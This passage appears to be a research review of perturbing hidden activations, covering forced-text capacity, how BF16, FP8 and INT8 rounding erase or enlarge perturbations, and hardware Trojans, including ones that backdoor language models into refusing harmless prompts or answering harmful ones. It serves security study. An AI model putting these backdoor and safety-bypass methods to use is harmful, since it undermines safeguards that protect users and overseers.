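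Fort did not limit the size of δ and left size-limited perturbations to future work, which is a more serious gap for anyone interested in rounding. Each Adam step changes an entry by at most roughly the learning rate, so 300 steps could change an activation by up to about 30. The results therefore apply to someone who can overwrite activations freely, such as the operator of a retrieval component, but not to a provider who must keep δ within a rounding tolerance.

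### Larger models

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement most closely in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They placed one vector in front of the text and trained it for up to 5,000 steps, until the model reproduced a chosen passage. They used the same upper limit, dp / log₂V, and tested models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Their random text consisted of dictionary words, not random tokens. Many words span several tokens, and the later tokens in a word are easier to guess, so the token counts aren't directly comparable with κ. They also report how many bits the vector removes from the text's total cross-entropy, which allows a fairer comparison. Dividing that number by d gives the following figures for random words.

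| Model | d | Bits per activation, Fort | Bits per activation, Kuratov and colleagues | χ from Kuratov and colleagues, with p = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 24.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 1.07 | 0.62 | 26.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 29.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 39.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | not tested | 1.11 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | not tested | 1.11 | 14.4 |

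Fort's estimate of about one bit per activation therefore also holds in a newer and larger model. The two Llama models also fit the prediction that control grows with d. Control depends on the type of model too, since a vector of the same dimension controls twice as many bits in Llama-3.2-1B as in Pythia-1.4B.

Kuratov and colleagues confirm that control grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. In Llama-3.2-1B, one vector was enough for 512 tokens of book text, and 16 vectors were enough for 7,168, or 14 times as many. They also found that the limit depends on how surprising the text is rather than on its length. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens from books but only 792 tokens of random words. An attacker who wants fluent prose can therefore force a longer passage than κ suggests. The gap was small for Pythia-1.4B, at 160 tokens against 139, which may be why Fort saw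 little difference in early trials with natural text.

The results depend heavily on the search settings. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) trained vectors for Pythia-1.4B at several step sizes. The vectors could force an average of 188 tokens of book text at the smallest step size and 558 at the largest. Some of the differences between models in both tables may therefore come from the search rather than the models.

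### Does the model really write the whole text?

Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly. They used teacher forcing, which means that the model sees the correct earlier tokens even if it would have written different ones. In an attack, the model has to continue from its own earlier tokens. Tarasov and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B and got 99.1% of tokens right under teacher forcing, but only 0.4% when the model wrote the text by itself. The errors under teacher forcing were mostly in the first two tokens, so when the model wrote by itself, the rest of the text followed from a wrong beginning.

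The researchers next extended the target one token at a time and required every token to be correct. In Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for an average of 1,438 tokens of book text. The paper's main results also list the model's own writing as 100% correct, but the measurement in an appendix is only 68.5%.

The cause is rounding. Training processes the whole text at once, while ordinary generation adds one token at a time. Attention sums its terms in a different order for each text length, which slightly changes the logits. The search had stopped as soon as each correct token was barely ahead, so a tiny change could put another token first. Switching to FP32 didn't fix this, but running generation at the same fixed length as training recovered most of the lost tokens.

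The attacker can instead require each target token to outscore every other token by a set margin. With a margin of at least 1 logit and extra training weight on tokens that fell short, Llama-3.1-8B wrote every text perfectly, but the average length fell by about half, to 700 tokens. Fort's searches also stopped as soon as the target tokens scored highest, so some of those perturbations might fail on a machine that rounds differently.

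### Distance and depth

Fort tested whether δ loses strength when other text separates it from the target. In Pythia-70M, putting up to 100 random tokens between them made no visible difference. Beyond that, κ fell in proportion to the logarithm of the distance, to about 8 tokens at a distance of 2,000.

Tarasov and colleagues found no such decline in SmolLM2-1.7B. One vector controlled about 360 tokens when either 128 or 1,024 tokens separated it from the passage it controlled, and 335 when none did. The separating tokens were real text from the same book as the target, not random tokens, so either the larger model or the more natural text could explain the difference. In both studies, an attacker could hide the altered vector far from the passage it controlled.

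The layer where δ is added should also matter. Token positions influence each other only through attention, so a δ added after the last attention step can affect only the output at its own position. Fort reports that perturbing later layers worked equally well in exploratory runs, which cannot be true all the way to the end of the model, and gives no measurements. Tarasov and colleagues also cut models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them. One vector controlled 119 tokens in Qwen3-8B with one layer, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36, which suggests that a model needs several layers to reconstruct a long text from one vector.

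An attacker can control many more tokens by perturbing every layer than by perturbing only the input. With a separate trained vector at each of its 16 layers, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 4,096 tokens, about ten times as many as with a single vector at the input.

An attacker who can intervene repeatedly doesn't need to encode the whole text in one δ. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes an attack that adds a new perturbation to a hidden layer at each of several chosen generation steps. Each δ then has to force only one token, so κ doesn't limit the length of the text. This attack suits a cloud provider, which handles every step, better than someone who supplies a single retrieved document.

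### Lower precision

Nobody appears to have repeated Fort's measurement with FP8 or INT8 activations. Neither Kuratov and colleagues nor Tarasov and colleagues tested formats below 16 bits. If χ stayed constant, halving p would halve κ. But if models respond to only one or two bits per activation, as the measurements suggest, κ might hardly change.

The counting limit itself offers little protection. With 8-bit activations, it would still allow one perturbation to control 262 tokens in Fort's example, over ten times the 24 that Fort achieved. Even with one bit per activation, it would allow 33.

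Indirect evidence suggests that models can do without much of their precision. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports that storing a model's weights in 4 bits shifts the activations after its last layer by about 24.5% in relative L2 norm, yet the model remains useful. That result concerns ordinary text, and a vector that encodes hundreds of exact tokens could be more fragile. Tarasov and colleagues took a two-dimensional slice of the space around their trained vectors and measured the area where at least 90% of tokens were still correct. This area was about a hundred times smaller for the longest texts than for the shortest, so rounding is more likely to spoil a δ that controls a long passage.

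Precision sets a hard limit on what some small networks can compute. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer with H attention heads and p bits of precision cannot check whether two m-bit strings are equal if H(d + 1)p < m. For the toy network in its experiments, which has two heads and d = 4, the bound is 160 bits in FP16 and 80 in FP8. A language model has far more layers and activations, so this bound is of little use for estimating how many tokens an attacker could control in one.

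## Which perturbations survive a chip's number format?

The searches described so far mostly treat δ as a list of real numbers. A chip replaces each entry of h + δ with a nearby value that its number format can hold, which can erase, enlarge or cap the change.

### How chips store numbers

Floating point is scientific notation in binary. Each number has a sign, an exponent e and a significand, which is a binary fraction from 1 up to 2. The number's value is ±2^e × significand. The significand always starts with 1, so the format doesn't need to store that digit.

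FP8 E4M3 has one sign bit, four exponent bits and three bits for the digits after the leading 1. It represents −6.5 as −2² × 1.625. The sign bit is 1. The exponent bits hold 9, which is 2 + 7, because the format adds 7 to every exponent to avoid storing negative numbers. The last three bits hold 5, because 1.625 is 1 + 5/8.

INT8 stores a whole number from −128 to 127, which software multiplies by a scale s. Neighbouring values are therefore s apart, whatever their size.

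| Format | Significant bits | Largest value | Spacing just above 1 | Spacing near 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 | 0.0000076 |
| FP16 | 11 | 65,504 | 0.00098 | 0.0625 |
| BF16 | 8 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 | 0.5 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 448 | 0.125 | 8 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 3 | 57,344 | 0.25 | 16 |
| INT8 with scale s | 7, plus a sign | 127s | s | s |

The significant bits include the leading 1. The figures for the 16- and 32-bit formats come from *Avoiding breakdown in incomplete factorizations in low precision arithmetic* (2024) and *Hawkeye* (2026). Those for FP8 come from the *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)*, an industry standard by Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues (2023), and the INT8 range comes from *A Power-Efficient Hardware Implementation of L-Mul* (2024). FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses three more of them for the exponent, which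 gives it the range of FP32 but makes it eight times coarser than FP16.

### When a change rounds away

The spacings in the table follow from the number of significant bits, p. The significand has p − 1 binary digits after the point, so its smallest step is 2^−(p−1). For numbers between 2^e and 2^(e+1), multiplying that step by 2^e gives

spacing = 2^(e−p+1).

BF16 has a precision p of 8 bits, and 200 lies between 2⁷ and 2⁸, so the spacing between representable numbers there is 2⁰ = 1. BF16 can hold 200 and 201 but nothing in between. The spacing doubles at every power of two.

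Chips normally round to the nearest value the format can hold. If an activation already sits on such a value, adding less than half the local spacing leaves it unchanged, while adding more moves it by at least one full spacing. In BF16, half the spacing is between 2⁻⁹ and 2⁻⁸ of the activation's magnitude, so a change of less than 0.2% always vanishes and a change of more than 0.4% never does.

This effect also makes it harder to reconstruct a network's weights from a chip's power consumption. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues explain in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) that adding a small term to a large running sum may leave the stored sum unchanged, in which case several candidate weights give the same result.

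Floating-point values are spaced half as far apart just below a power of two as just above it. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) gives the example of 1, whose neighbors in BF16 are 1 + 2⁻⁷ and 1 − 2⁻⁸, so a decrease can be half as large as an increase and still change the stored value. The paper also measures how much of a planned change rounding can remove, though for weights rather than activations. In the language model Qwen3-8B, only 6.72% of the weights crossed a BF16 step, and the change along the direction of interest shrank to about 20% of its intended size.

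The half-spacing rule also assumes that the chip has already rounded h. Matrix multiplications usually produce FP32 results, which the chip rounds afterwards. If an attacker adds δ before that rounding, even a tiny δ can sometimes move the stored value by a full step. In E4M3, 200 lies exactly halfway between the neighbouring values 192 and 208, and the standard tie-breaking rule rounds it to 192, whose last bit is 0. Adding 0.421 first makes it round to 208, so the stored activation changes by 16.

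Some systems use stochastic rounding, in which the chance of rounding up equals the number's distance above the nearest lower representable value, as a fraction of the step between representable values. A change of a tenth of a step then has a 90% chance of having no effect and a 10% chance of becoming a full step, so it survives on average.

*Lost in Rounding* (Weng, Chen and Liu, 2026) tests six language models that keep a running state and update it after every token. Storing the state in BF16 instead of FP32 made five of them reason at greater length on 590 maths problems, by 7% to 27% on average. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 70.8%, because many more of its answers ran into the length limit. Stochastic rounding in the same 16 bits raised it to 87.6%. Losing one small update does little harm, but ordinary rounding can lose the same kind of update at every token. If someone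 repeatedly added a small δ to the state, it could disappear in the same way, but under stochastic rounding it would build up.

### The four-entry example in BF16

The earlier example had a margin of 2 and a gradient w = (3, −1, 0.5, 2). The shortest δ that removed the margin was (0.421, −0.140, 0.070, 0.281), with a length of 0.530. That calculation didn't depend on the activations h, but rounding depends on them. Suppose that h = (200, 1, 0.125, 8), which BF16 can hold exactly.

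| Activation | Planned change | Spacing at the new value | Change after rounding | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +0.421 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.140 | 0.0039 | −0.141 | 0.141 |
| 0.125 | +0.070 | 0.00098 | +0.070 | 0.035 |
| 8 | +0.281 | 0.0625 | +0.250 | 0.500 |

The margin falls by about 0.68 instead of 2, so the attack fails. The first entry had the steepest gradient and was supposed to produce most of the drop, but its change is less than half a step, so rounding removes it.

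The attacker could move that entry a full step, to 201. This δ has length 1 and lowers the margin by 3, which is more than enough. The attacker could instead leave that entry alone and change only the other three. The Euclidean formula then gives a δ of (0, −0.381, 0.190, 0.762), with length 2/√5.25, or about 0.873.

Rounding turns this δ into (0, −0.383, 0.191, 0.75), which lowers the margin by only 1.979, so the attack fails by about 0.02. Moving the second activation six more steps, for a total change of −0.406, brings the margin to −0.002, and the attack succeeds with a δ of length 0.874. BF16 therefore makes the shortest successful δ about 65% longer and moves it away from the large activation.

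Other formats keep different amounts of the original δ. The next table assumes the chip has already stored h in each format. For INT8, all four entries share a scale of 200/127, which is just large enough to represent 200.

| Format | What remains of δ | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | almost everything | 2.00 |
| FP16 | (0.375, −0.140, 0.070, 0.281) | 1.86 |
| BF16 | (0, −0.141, 0.070, 0.250) | 0.68 |
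| FP8 E4M3 | (0, −0.125, 0.063, 0) | 0.16 |
| INT8 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

None of this makes the later layers harder to fool in principle. In INT8, the smallest increase an attacker can make to the fourth activation is one step, or about 1.57, which lowers the margin by 3.15.

### Overflow and saturation

A format's largest value sets an upper limit on the size of δ. In FP16, that value is 65,504, and anything from 65,520 upwards rounds to infinity. Later operations may subtract infinity from infinity or divide infinity by infinity, which produces NaN ("not a number"). NaN then spreads through most calculations that use it. An attacker can use this to break the model, but not to make it produce a chosen output. BF16's range is so large that a sensible attack will hardly ever overflow it.

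E4M3 has no infinity. For numbers that are too large, the FP8 standard requires both a saturating mode, which returns 448, and a non-saturating mode, which returns NaN. Vasilev (2026), in *Golden Ruler*, found that converting 1,000 to E4M3 gives 448 under AMD's convention and NaN in a Google software library. An attacker who pushes an activation out of range therefore needs to know which convention applies.

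Integer formats usually saturate. In the INT8 example, 200 already corresponds to 127, so the first activation can't increase, however large δ is. This is common because 8-bit systems choose scales that leave little room at the top. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) describes the general approach for FP8 as bringing the largest magnitude in a tensor close to the format's maximum. If the software fixes the scale in advance from ordinary data, it will clip any activation that δ pushes far beyond the ordinary range. That would limit attacks like Fort's, which put no cap on the size of δ.

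Recomputing the scale for every input avoids the clipping, but it lets an attacker erase small activations by enlarging one other activation. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat et al., 2023) defines an 8-bit integer format in which 32 numbers share one scale, based on the largest of them. If the largest is 200, the spacing between representable values is 2 for the whole block. If an attacker raises it to 2,000, the spacing becomes 16, and any of the other 31 numbers smaller than 8 in magnitude rounds to zero.

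### Why a rounded solution needs another test

Rounding the four-entry solution made it fail, and a few further steps repaired it. Researchers have measured the same problem on images, where it is simpler because the allowed values are evenly spaced. A pixel in an ordinary image file is a whole number from 0 to 255, but most attacks treat pixels as real numbers. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, looked at 25 papers from two 2019 conferences and found that 88% of them produced pixel values that such a file cannot store.

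FGSM, a one-step attack, changes every pixel by the same amount ε. Rounding to the nearest whole number cancels the whole attack if ε is below 0.5 and enlarges every change to 1 if ε is between 0.5 and 1. Bonnet and colleagues attacked the classifier ResNet-18 on 1,000 photographs with FGSM and three stronger methods. All four needed only small changes to fool the classifier before rounding, but rounding ruined the attacks.

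Their remedy is to choose the direction of rounding separately for each pixel. Let u be the planned change to a pixel, q the adjustment that makes it a whole number, and g the rate at which the attacker's loss rises with that pixel. Each pixel takes whichever of its two neighbouring values gives the smaller

(u + q)² + λgq.

The first term favours small changes, and the second favours rounding in the direction that helps the attack. At λ = 0, every pixel rounds towards its original value, so changes smaller than 1 disappear. At a very large λ, every pixel rounds in the helpful direction, which distorts the image more than necessary. Bonnet and colleagues search for the smallest λ that still fools the classifier.

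The search runs the real classifier on each candidate, up to 18 times per image, because the linear approximation was often poor for ordinary networks. With this method, the three stronger attacks worked almost as well as without rounding, and FGSM worked better, with a success rate ten percentage points higher at a typical change of 0.4 per pixel. Coarse pixels had therefore stopped the attacks only because the attacks were not designed to handle them.

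The same approach should work on activations, except that the size of a step depends on the size of the activation. The attacker should test each candidate in the target's number format, since the later layers also round their results.

Rounding can also create solutions that shouldn't exist. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked classifiers that came with a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation is supposed to change the answer. They used the gradient to choose a direction, moved almost to the edge of the radius, and tried many neighbouring floating-point values. PGD alone couldn't find such solutions, because they depend on rounding errors that the gradient doesn't reflect. The search broke the guarantee for more than half of random linear classifiers and for up to 15% of the images they tested on a small neural network. When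 they also allowed for rounding in the measured length of δ, the success rates were lower but not zero.

### Very large activations in language models

Language models have much wider gaps between activations than the one between 200 and 0.125. A handful of their activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical one, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), which calls them the main obstacle to low-precision training and inference. These massive activations sit at a single token position and hardly vary with the input. They are milder in small models, where *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) found that the largest activations stayed well below 100.

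In BF16, representable values near 2,000 are 8 apart, so changing an activation of 2,000 by less than 4 has no effect. Activations of ordinary size in the same tensor keep their finer spacing, so an attacker can perturb those instead. In INT8 with one scale for the whole tensor, an activation of 2,000 forces a spacing of about 16 on every value, and any activation smaller than about 8 becomes zero. This coarse spacing blocks small changes throughout the tensor but also destroys useful information.

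Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues measured that damage by converting trained 16-bit models to 8 bits. BERT Base, a language model that answers questions about a text, scored 88.2 in 16 bits, 88.1 in E4M3 and 76.9 in INT8. People who want a usable model therefore have a reason to avoid INT8, which would erase the most perturbations, or to give large activations their own scale.

Massive activations are also attractive targets for anyone who can make large changes. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, set the four largest activations of a small GPT model to zero. Its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 26.0%, and the share of its predictions that stayed the same under an adversarial attack fell from 59.4% to 2.0%. Zeroing four random activations left that share at 57.3%. They argue that massive activations keep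 the network's state far from the points where its nonlinear functions switch. Rounding does not prevent this change, because every format can represent zero.

### Does low precision protect a network?

Low precision removes small changes, but rounding also interferes with the attacker's search, so some of the experiments that appeared to show low precision works as a defence were misleading. A rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and ordinary backpropagation finds no direction in which to move δ. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that this problem, known as gradient masking, makes a model look resistant when it is not. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) had already doubted an early claim that networks with one-bit weights and activations were robust, partly because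 their rounding was random and could mislead the attack.

Attackers commonly get around the zero gradient of rounding in two ways. They can use a straight-through estimator, which rounds as usual in the forward pass but treats the slope as 1 in the backward pass, or they can compute the perturbation δ on a full-precision copy of the model and transfer it to the low-precision one.

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, used the first method and found that low precision made an image classifier more vulnerable to attack. The full-precision classifier correctly labeled 39.3% of attacked images, compared with 30.2% with 5-bit activations and 14.1% with 3-bit activations. On unaltered images, the 5-bit version was as accurate as the full-precision one.

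Lin and colleagues traced the harmful effect of rounding to the hidden layers. They measured the relative L2 distance between the first layer's activations for a clean image and for the attacked one, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the distance when the attack changed pixels by up to about 3 out of 255. Above that, it increased the distance, because more activations crossed into the next rounding step and each crossing changed the rounded value by a full step. Later layers amplified the differences, so rounding could increase the distance even when the changes to the image were small. When Lin and colleagues trained the network not to amplify changes, the 5-bit version scored 51.8%, slightly better than the 49.1% at full precision.

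Other results suggest that lower precision can help against attacks. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021) found that using fewer bits made a digit classifier more robust once the attack exceeded a certain strength. But they rounded the weights rather than the activations, which moves the boundaries between classes and doesn't round δ. They also used only the one-step FGSM attack and couldn't rule out gradient masking. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites a study in which 8-bit networks on small devices resisted some attacks better than full-precision ones, but notes that these were existing attacks that didn't account for the hardware.

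More recent tests suggest that 8-bit precision makes little difference and that very low precision helps only against weak attacks. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that 2-bit and 4-bit image classifiers kept more of their accuracy than 32-bit ones when pixel changes were small, but lost it faster as the changes grew. Adversarial patches, which heavily alter a small area of the image, transferred well from 32-bit models to low-precision ones.

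The most careful comparison is *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026), which tested networks that classify brain signals. PGD with 20 steps and five restarts reduced one network's accuracy from about 57% to 22.8% in FP32 and 22.6% in INT8. To check for gradient masking, the researchers computed perturbations on the FP32 network and applied them to the INT8 one, whose accuracy fell to 22.8%. If rounding had been hiding the gradient, these transferred attacks should have worked much better than the direct ones. They then ran the INT8 version on a small Nvidia device, where about 98% of the predictions under attack matched the simulation. The device used FP32 for some operations, so this didn't test pure integer arithmetic.

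All these attacks altered the input, so the earlier layers had already reshaped the change by the time a hidden layer rounded it. A simple calculation illustrates how rounding can protect against a δ added directly to the activations. In the earlier example, moving each of 4,096 activations with gradients of 0.1 by about 0.005 removed a margin of 2. If each activation has a magnitude of about 3, where the BF16 spacing is 0.0156, all 4,096 changes round away and the margin stays at 2. The attacker has to move fewer activations by a full step each instead.

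| Format | Step | Activations to change | Length of δ | Relative L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | any | 4,096 | 0.31 | 0.16% |
| BF16 | 0.0156 | 1,281 | 0.56 | 0.29% |
| FP8 E4M3 | 0.25 | 81 | 2.25 | 1.2% |

If the spacing is s and every gradient has absolute value |w|, the attacker needs about m/(|w|s) changes of size s. The length of δ is then about √(ms/|w|), which grows only with the square root of the spacing. E4M3 is 16 times coarser than BF16, but δ becomes only four times longer. The attacker also changes far fewer activations in E4M3, which suits someone who needs to keep that number small, such as a chip designer. In a real network, the gradients differ from entry to entry, and the attacker would start with the activations where a step lowers the margin most for its size.

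## Can a perturbation be built into the chip?

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit made up of a trigger and a payload that applies δ when the trigger fires. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, note that these circuits can be as small as a single logic gate, and that tests usually miss them because the trigger rarely fires.

The review *Secure machine learning hardware* (2025) lists such Trojans among the main threats to chips that run neural networks. The evidence so far comes from research, and Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *HAMLOCK* that nobody has observed widespread incidents on these chips.

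Activations are a natural place for a payload to act. A small switch at a neuron's output can substitute another value, which can affect many neurons in the next layer. The stored weights stay correct, so checking them does not reveal the substitution. *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (Ghavami, Movi and colleagues, 2021) instead flips bits in the stored weights, and a changed weight stays in place for every later input.

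### Clements and Lao's attack

In 2018, Clements and Lao introduced hardware Trojans to research on neural networks. Their attacker chooses a trigger image and a layer to alter, then runs the network on the image to get the activations h at that layer. An algorithm then uses saliency selection to pick activations and changes them one at a time until the network gives the answer the attacker wants. If an activation reaches its permitted limit, the algorithm leaves it there and changes others.

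The payload has to produce these changes, which together make up δ. The trigger circuit detects the activations that the chosen image causes one layer earlier. For the payload, Clements and Lao suggest a switch that selects the malicious value, or altered multipliers that give wrong results only for those activations. They simulated the attack in software without building either circuit, and used the number of altered neurons to indicate how much hardware it would need.

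The limit on the altered activations depends on the nonlinear function. Tanh only produces values between −1 and 1, so the altered activations have to stay in that range. ReLU has no upper limit in theory, but on a chip the number format sets one. Clements and Lao treated their ReLU networks as unbounded, so their results don't include the clipping that an 8-bit format could cause.

The table gives the average number of neurons altered in classifiers of handwritten digits, calculated from the percentages in the paper. A "real digit" trigger is an image from the test set, which would not look suspicious to a person.

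| Layer | Neurons | tanh, random image, chosen class | ReLU, random image, chosen class | ReLU, real digit, chosen class | ReLU, real digit, any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,680 | 30 | 9 | 28 | 27 |
| 2 | 31,360 | 31 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| 3 | 11,760 | 46 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 4 | 15,680 | 34 | 11 | 14 | 20 |
| 5 | 5,880 | 89 | 5 | 23 | 2 |
| 6 | 150 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

In every case, at least 95% of the attacks succeeded, and the network's predictions on the test images did not change.

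The paper's best-known figure is an average of 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth hidden layer of a seven-layer network, or about 2 out of 5,880. The abstract gives this as the share that must be perturbed to force a specified class, but in the results it is the figure for the untargeted attack, where any wrong class counts. Forcing a specified class from a real digit required perturbing 0.39%, or about 23 neurons.

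The attack had to alter more neurons in the tanh networks than in the ReLU networks in every layer shown, and 17 times as many in the fifth. A narrow activation range therefore seems to make the attack much harder, although the two kinds of network also differ in their trained weights.

The real minimum is probably lower than some of these numbers. Any attack that forces a chosen wrong class also counts as an untargeted success, so an untargeted attack should never need more neurons than a targeted one. In layers 2 and 4 it used more, which suggests the greedy search missed smaller solutions.

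Small colour photographs were harder to use as triggers. In the second layer of that classifier, a real photograph required altering about 266 neurons, compared with 30 for a random image.

### Which layers are most sensitive?

Liu, Wang and Chang (2020), in *Vulnerability analysis on noise-injection based hardware attack on deep neural networks*, tested larger image classifiers by injecting noise into each layer of ten popular networks. In AlexNet and the VGG networks, which are older designs, the last convolutional layer was the most sensitive. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces one grid of activations, called a channel.

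The newer Inception, ResNet and DenseNet networks were sensitive in many more places. At more than 65% of their computational layers, changing as little as 0.1% of the elements, or one element per channel, could change the prediction. The more accurate networks were also more easily disturbed at particular layers. A designer with room for only a small payload would therefore have many places to put it. But these figures show how many activations changed, not by how much, and any wrong prediction counted as a success.

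### Faults in a finished chip

An attacker who did not alter a chip's design can still disturb the chip while it runs. In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) opened the package of a cheap microcontroller running a network with 12 hidden neurons and fired a laser pulse while the chip computed one neuron's activation. The pulse made the processor skip an instruction, which had a different effect for each activation function.

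| Function | Correct activation | Activation after the fault | Resulting δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | y | 0 | −y |
| Sigmoid | y | 1 − y | 1 − 2y |
| tanh | y | −y | −2y |

The attacker chooses when to trigger the fault but not the size of δ. Low precision does not protect against this attack, because the faulty activation is always an ordinary value that the format can represent. Faults in softmax produced either no output or invalid values, so Breier and colleagues could not use them.

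They then simulated faults in randomly chosen neurons in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier. To change the classifier's answer more than half the time, an attacker had to hit at least half of the layer's neurons with sigmoid or tanh activations, and three quarters with ReLU. A ReLU neuron that already outputs zero isn't affected by the fault, which probably explains part of the difference. Clements and Lao needed far fewer neurons because they chose both the neurons and the values.

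Later attacks disturbed the chip's clock instead, which doesn't require opening the package. If a clock cycle is too short, some calculations don't finish in time and pass wrong values to the next layer. Liu and colleagues describe an attack of this kind on nine image classifiers running on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. The attack required no knowledge of the model, and with glitches in 10% of the clock cycles it changed the answer more than 98% of the time for eight of the nine. A later version profiled the network first and glitched only two of the ten thousand to a million cycles needed to process each image. It succeeded 55% to 72% of the time, even when the object's angle and lighting varied.

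### What limits a built-in perturbation

Clements and Lao's Trojan has to work on only one image, but a Trojan that reacts to a sticker on any road sign, or a code word in any prompt, has to work on many inputs with the same circuit. In the linear approximation, a fixed perturbation δ must satisfy wₖ·δ > mₖ for every input k, where mₖ is that input's margin and wₖ is its gradient.

The earlier four-entry example had w = (3, −1, 0.5, 2) and m = 2. A second input might have w = (−1, 2, 0.5, 1) and the same margin. The shortest δ has length 0.53 for the first input alone and 0.80 for the second. The shortest one that works for both is about (0.25, 0.61, 0.32, 0.86), with length 1.13. Raising the first activation is the smallest single change that works for the first input, but it makes the second input harder to attack. With thousands of inputs, there are more such conflicts, and each extra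 activation that δ changes can require more circuitry.

*HAMLOCK* avoids most of this overhead by changing the model as well as the chip. The attacker edits the weights so that up to three neurons have unusually high activations whenever an image contains a small pattern, such as a red square. The trigger circuit only has to read each neuron's sign bit or its eight exponent bits, because a very large number has a large exponent. The payload then raises the exponent of the logit for the attacker's chosen class. The edited model still classifies images with the pattern correctly on ordinary hardware, but with the Trojan, all such images in three standard datasets received the attacker's chosen class. The extra area and power were as low as 0.01%.

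A tiny circuit can produce an enormous δ in FP32 by changing the exponent, because each step in the exponent doubles the value. Breier and colleagues calculate that flipping one exponent bit turns 2.43 into 622.08. Integer formats have no exponent to change, and a chip can also clip activations to a fixed range. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which clipping improved the accuracy of a faulty VGG network by about 69% on average. But no attacker chose the faults in that test, and an attacker could place the payload after the clipping circuit.

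The Trojan also has to go undetected during testing. Engineers can't test every input, but they can look for unexpected power use or delays. Most such methods need a chip known to be clean for comparison, and small differences between chips from the same factory can hide a small circuit.

A Trojan can also enter while an automated design tool converts a trained network into a circuit. *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes one that leaves the weights unchanged and modifies the last layer, where it raises or lowers a logit or swaps two of them. A counter triggers it, so it needs no special input. The Trojan passed through the tool's design process undetected and reduced accuracy on a real FPGA board, with only a modest increase in hardware.

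### Trojans for language models

*HAMLOCK*'s payload favours one fixed class, which is not enough to produce sensible text in reply to varied prompts. Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, first tried a fixed steering vector that makes a model refuse requests. In Llama-2-7B, this vector has 4,096 entries. With only the 2,048 largest, the model refused 82% of prompts containing the trigger. The rate fell to 62% with 512 entries and 27% with 100, compared with 7.5% with no vector. A fixed δ that works across prompts can therefore need too many entries for a small circuit.

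They solved this by editing the weights again. The edited model refuses when a few normally low activations are all unusually high, which ordinary text is unlikely to cause. The Trojan overwrites ten activations in each of two layers, so it stores only 20 values, and the model refused every triggered prompt in the same test. Most of the malicious behaviour is now in the weights, and δ triggers it.

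The trigger circuit makes up to eight comparisons, each checking whether one activation is larger than another, and fires only if all of them hold. Adding the same amount to both activations, or multiplying both by the same positive number, doesn't change the result. Rounding could change it, because a coarse format may make two nearby activations equal. This is rare in the published circuit, which compares 32-bit values.

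| Model | Goal | Success without the Trojan | Success with the Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Refuse harmless requests | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Answer harmful requests | 3.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refuse harmless requests | 9.4% | 99.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Answer harmful requests | 0% | 82.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | Refuse harmless requests | 1.3% | 91.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | Answer harmful requests | 10.1% | 78.2% |

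The trigger can also be a word the model writes itself. If someone asks for a recommendation and the model starts to name a certain company, the Trojan can turn the rest of the answer into a refusal. Screening prompts would not catch this attack, which worked more than 99% of the time.

Amgain and colleagues also added the Trojan to an open-source FPGA design. The number of lookup tables, the chip's basic logic elements, rose by four, from 232,998 to 233,002, and estimated power rose by 0.07%. These net differences between two compiled designs probably understate the size of the Trojan. Comparing two 32-bit numbers requires reading 64 bits, and a lookup table on this type of chip reads at most six, so four tables are too few. The design runs a model with only about 260,000 parameters, so the success rates above must come from simulating the Trojan on larger models.

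A chip that processes activations in 8 bits might weaken the attack. The Trojan writes its high values just before the chip rounds the activations to a lower precision, so a fixed scale could clip them.

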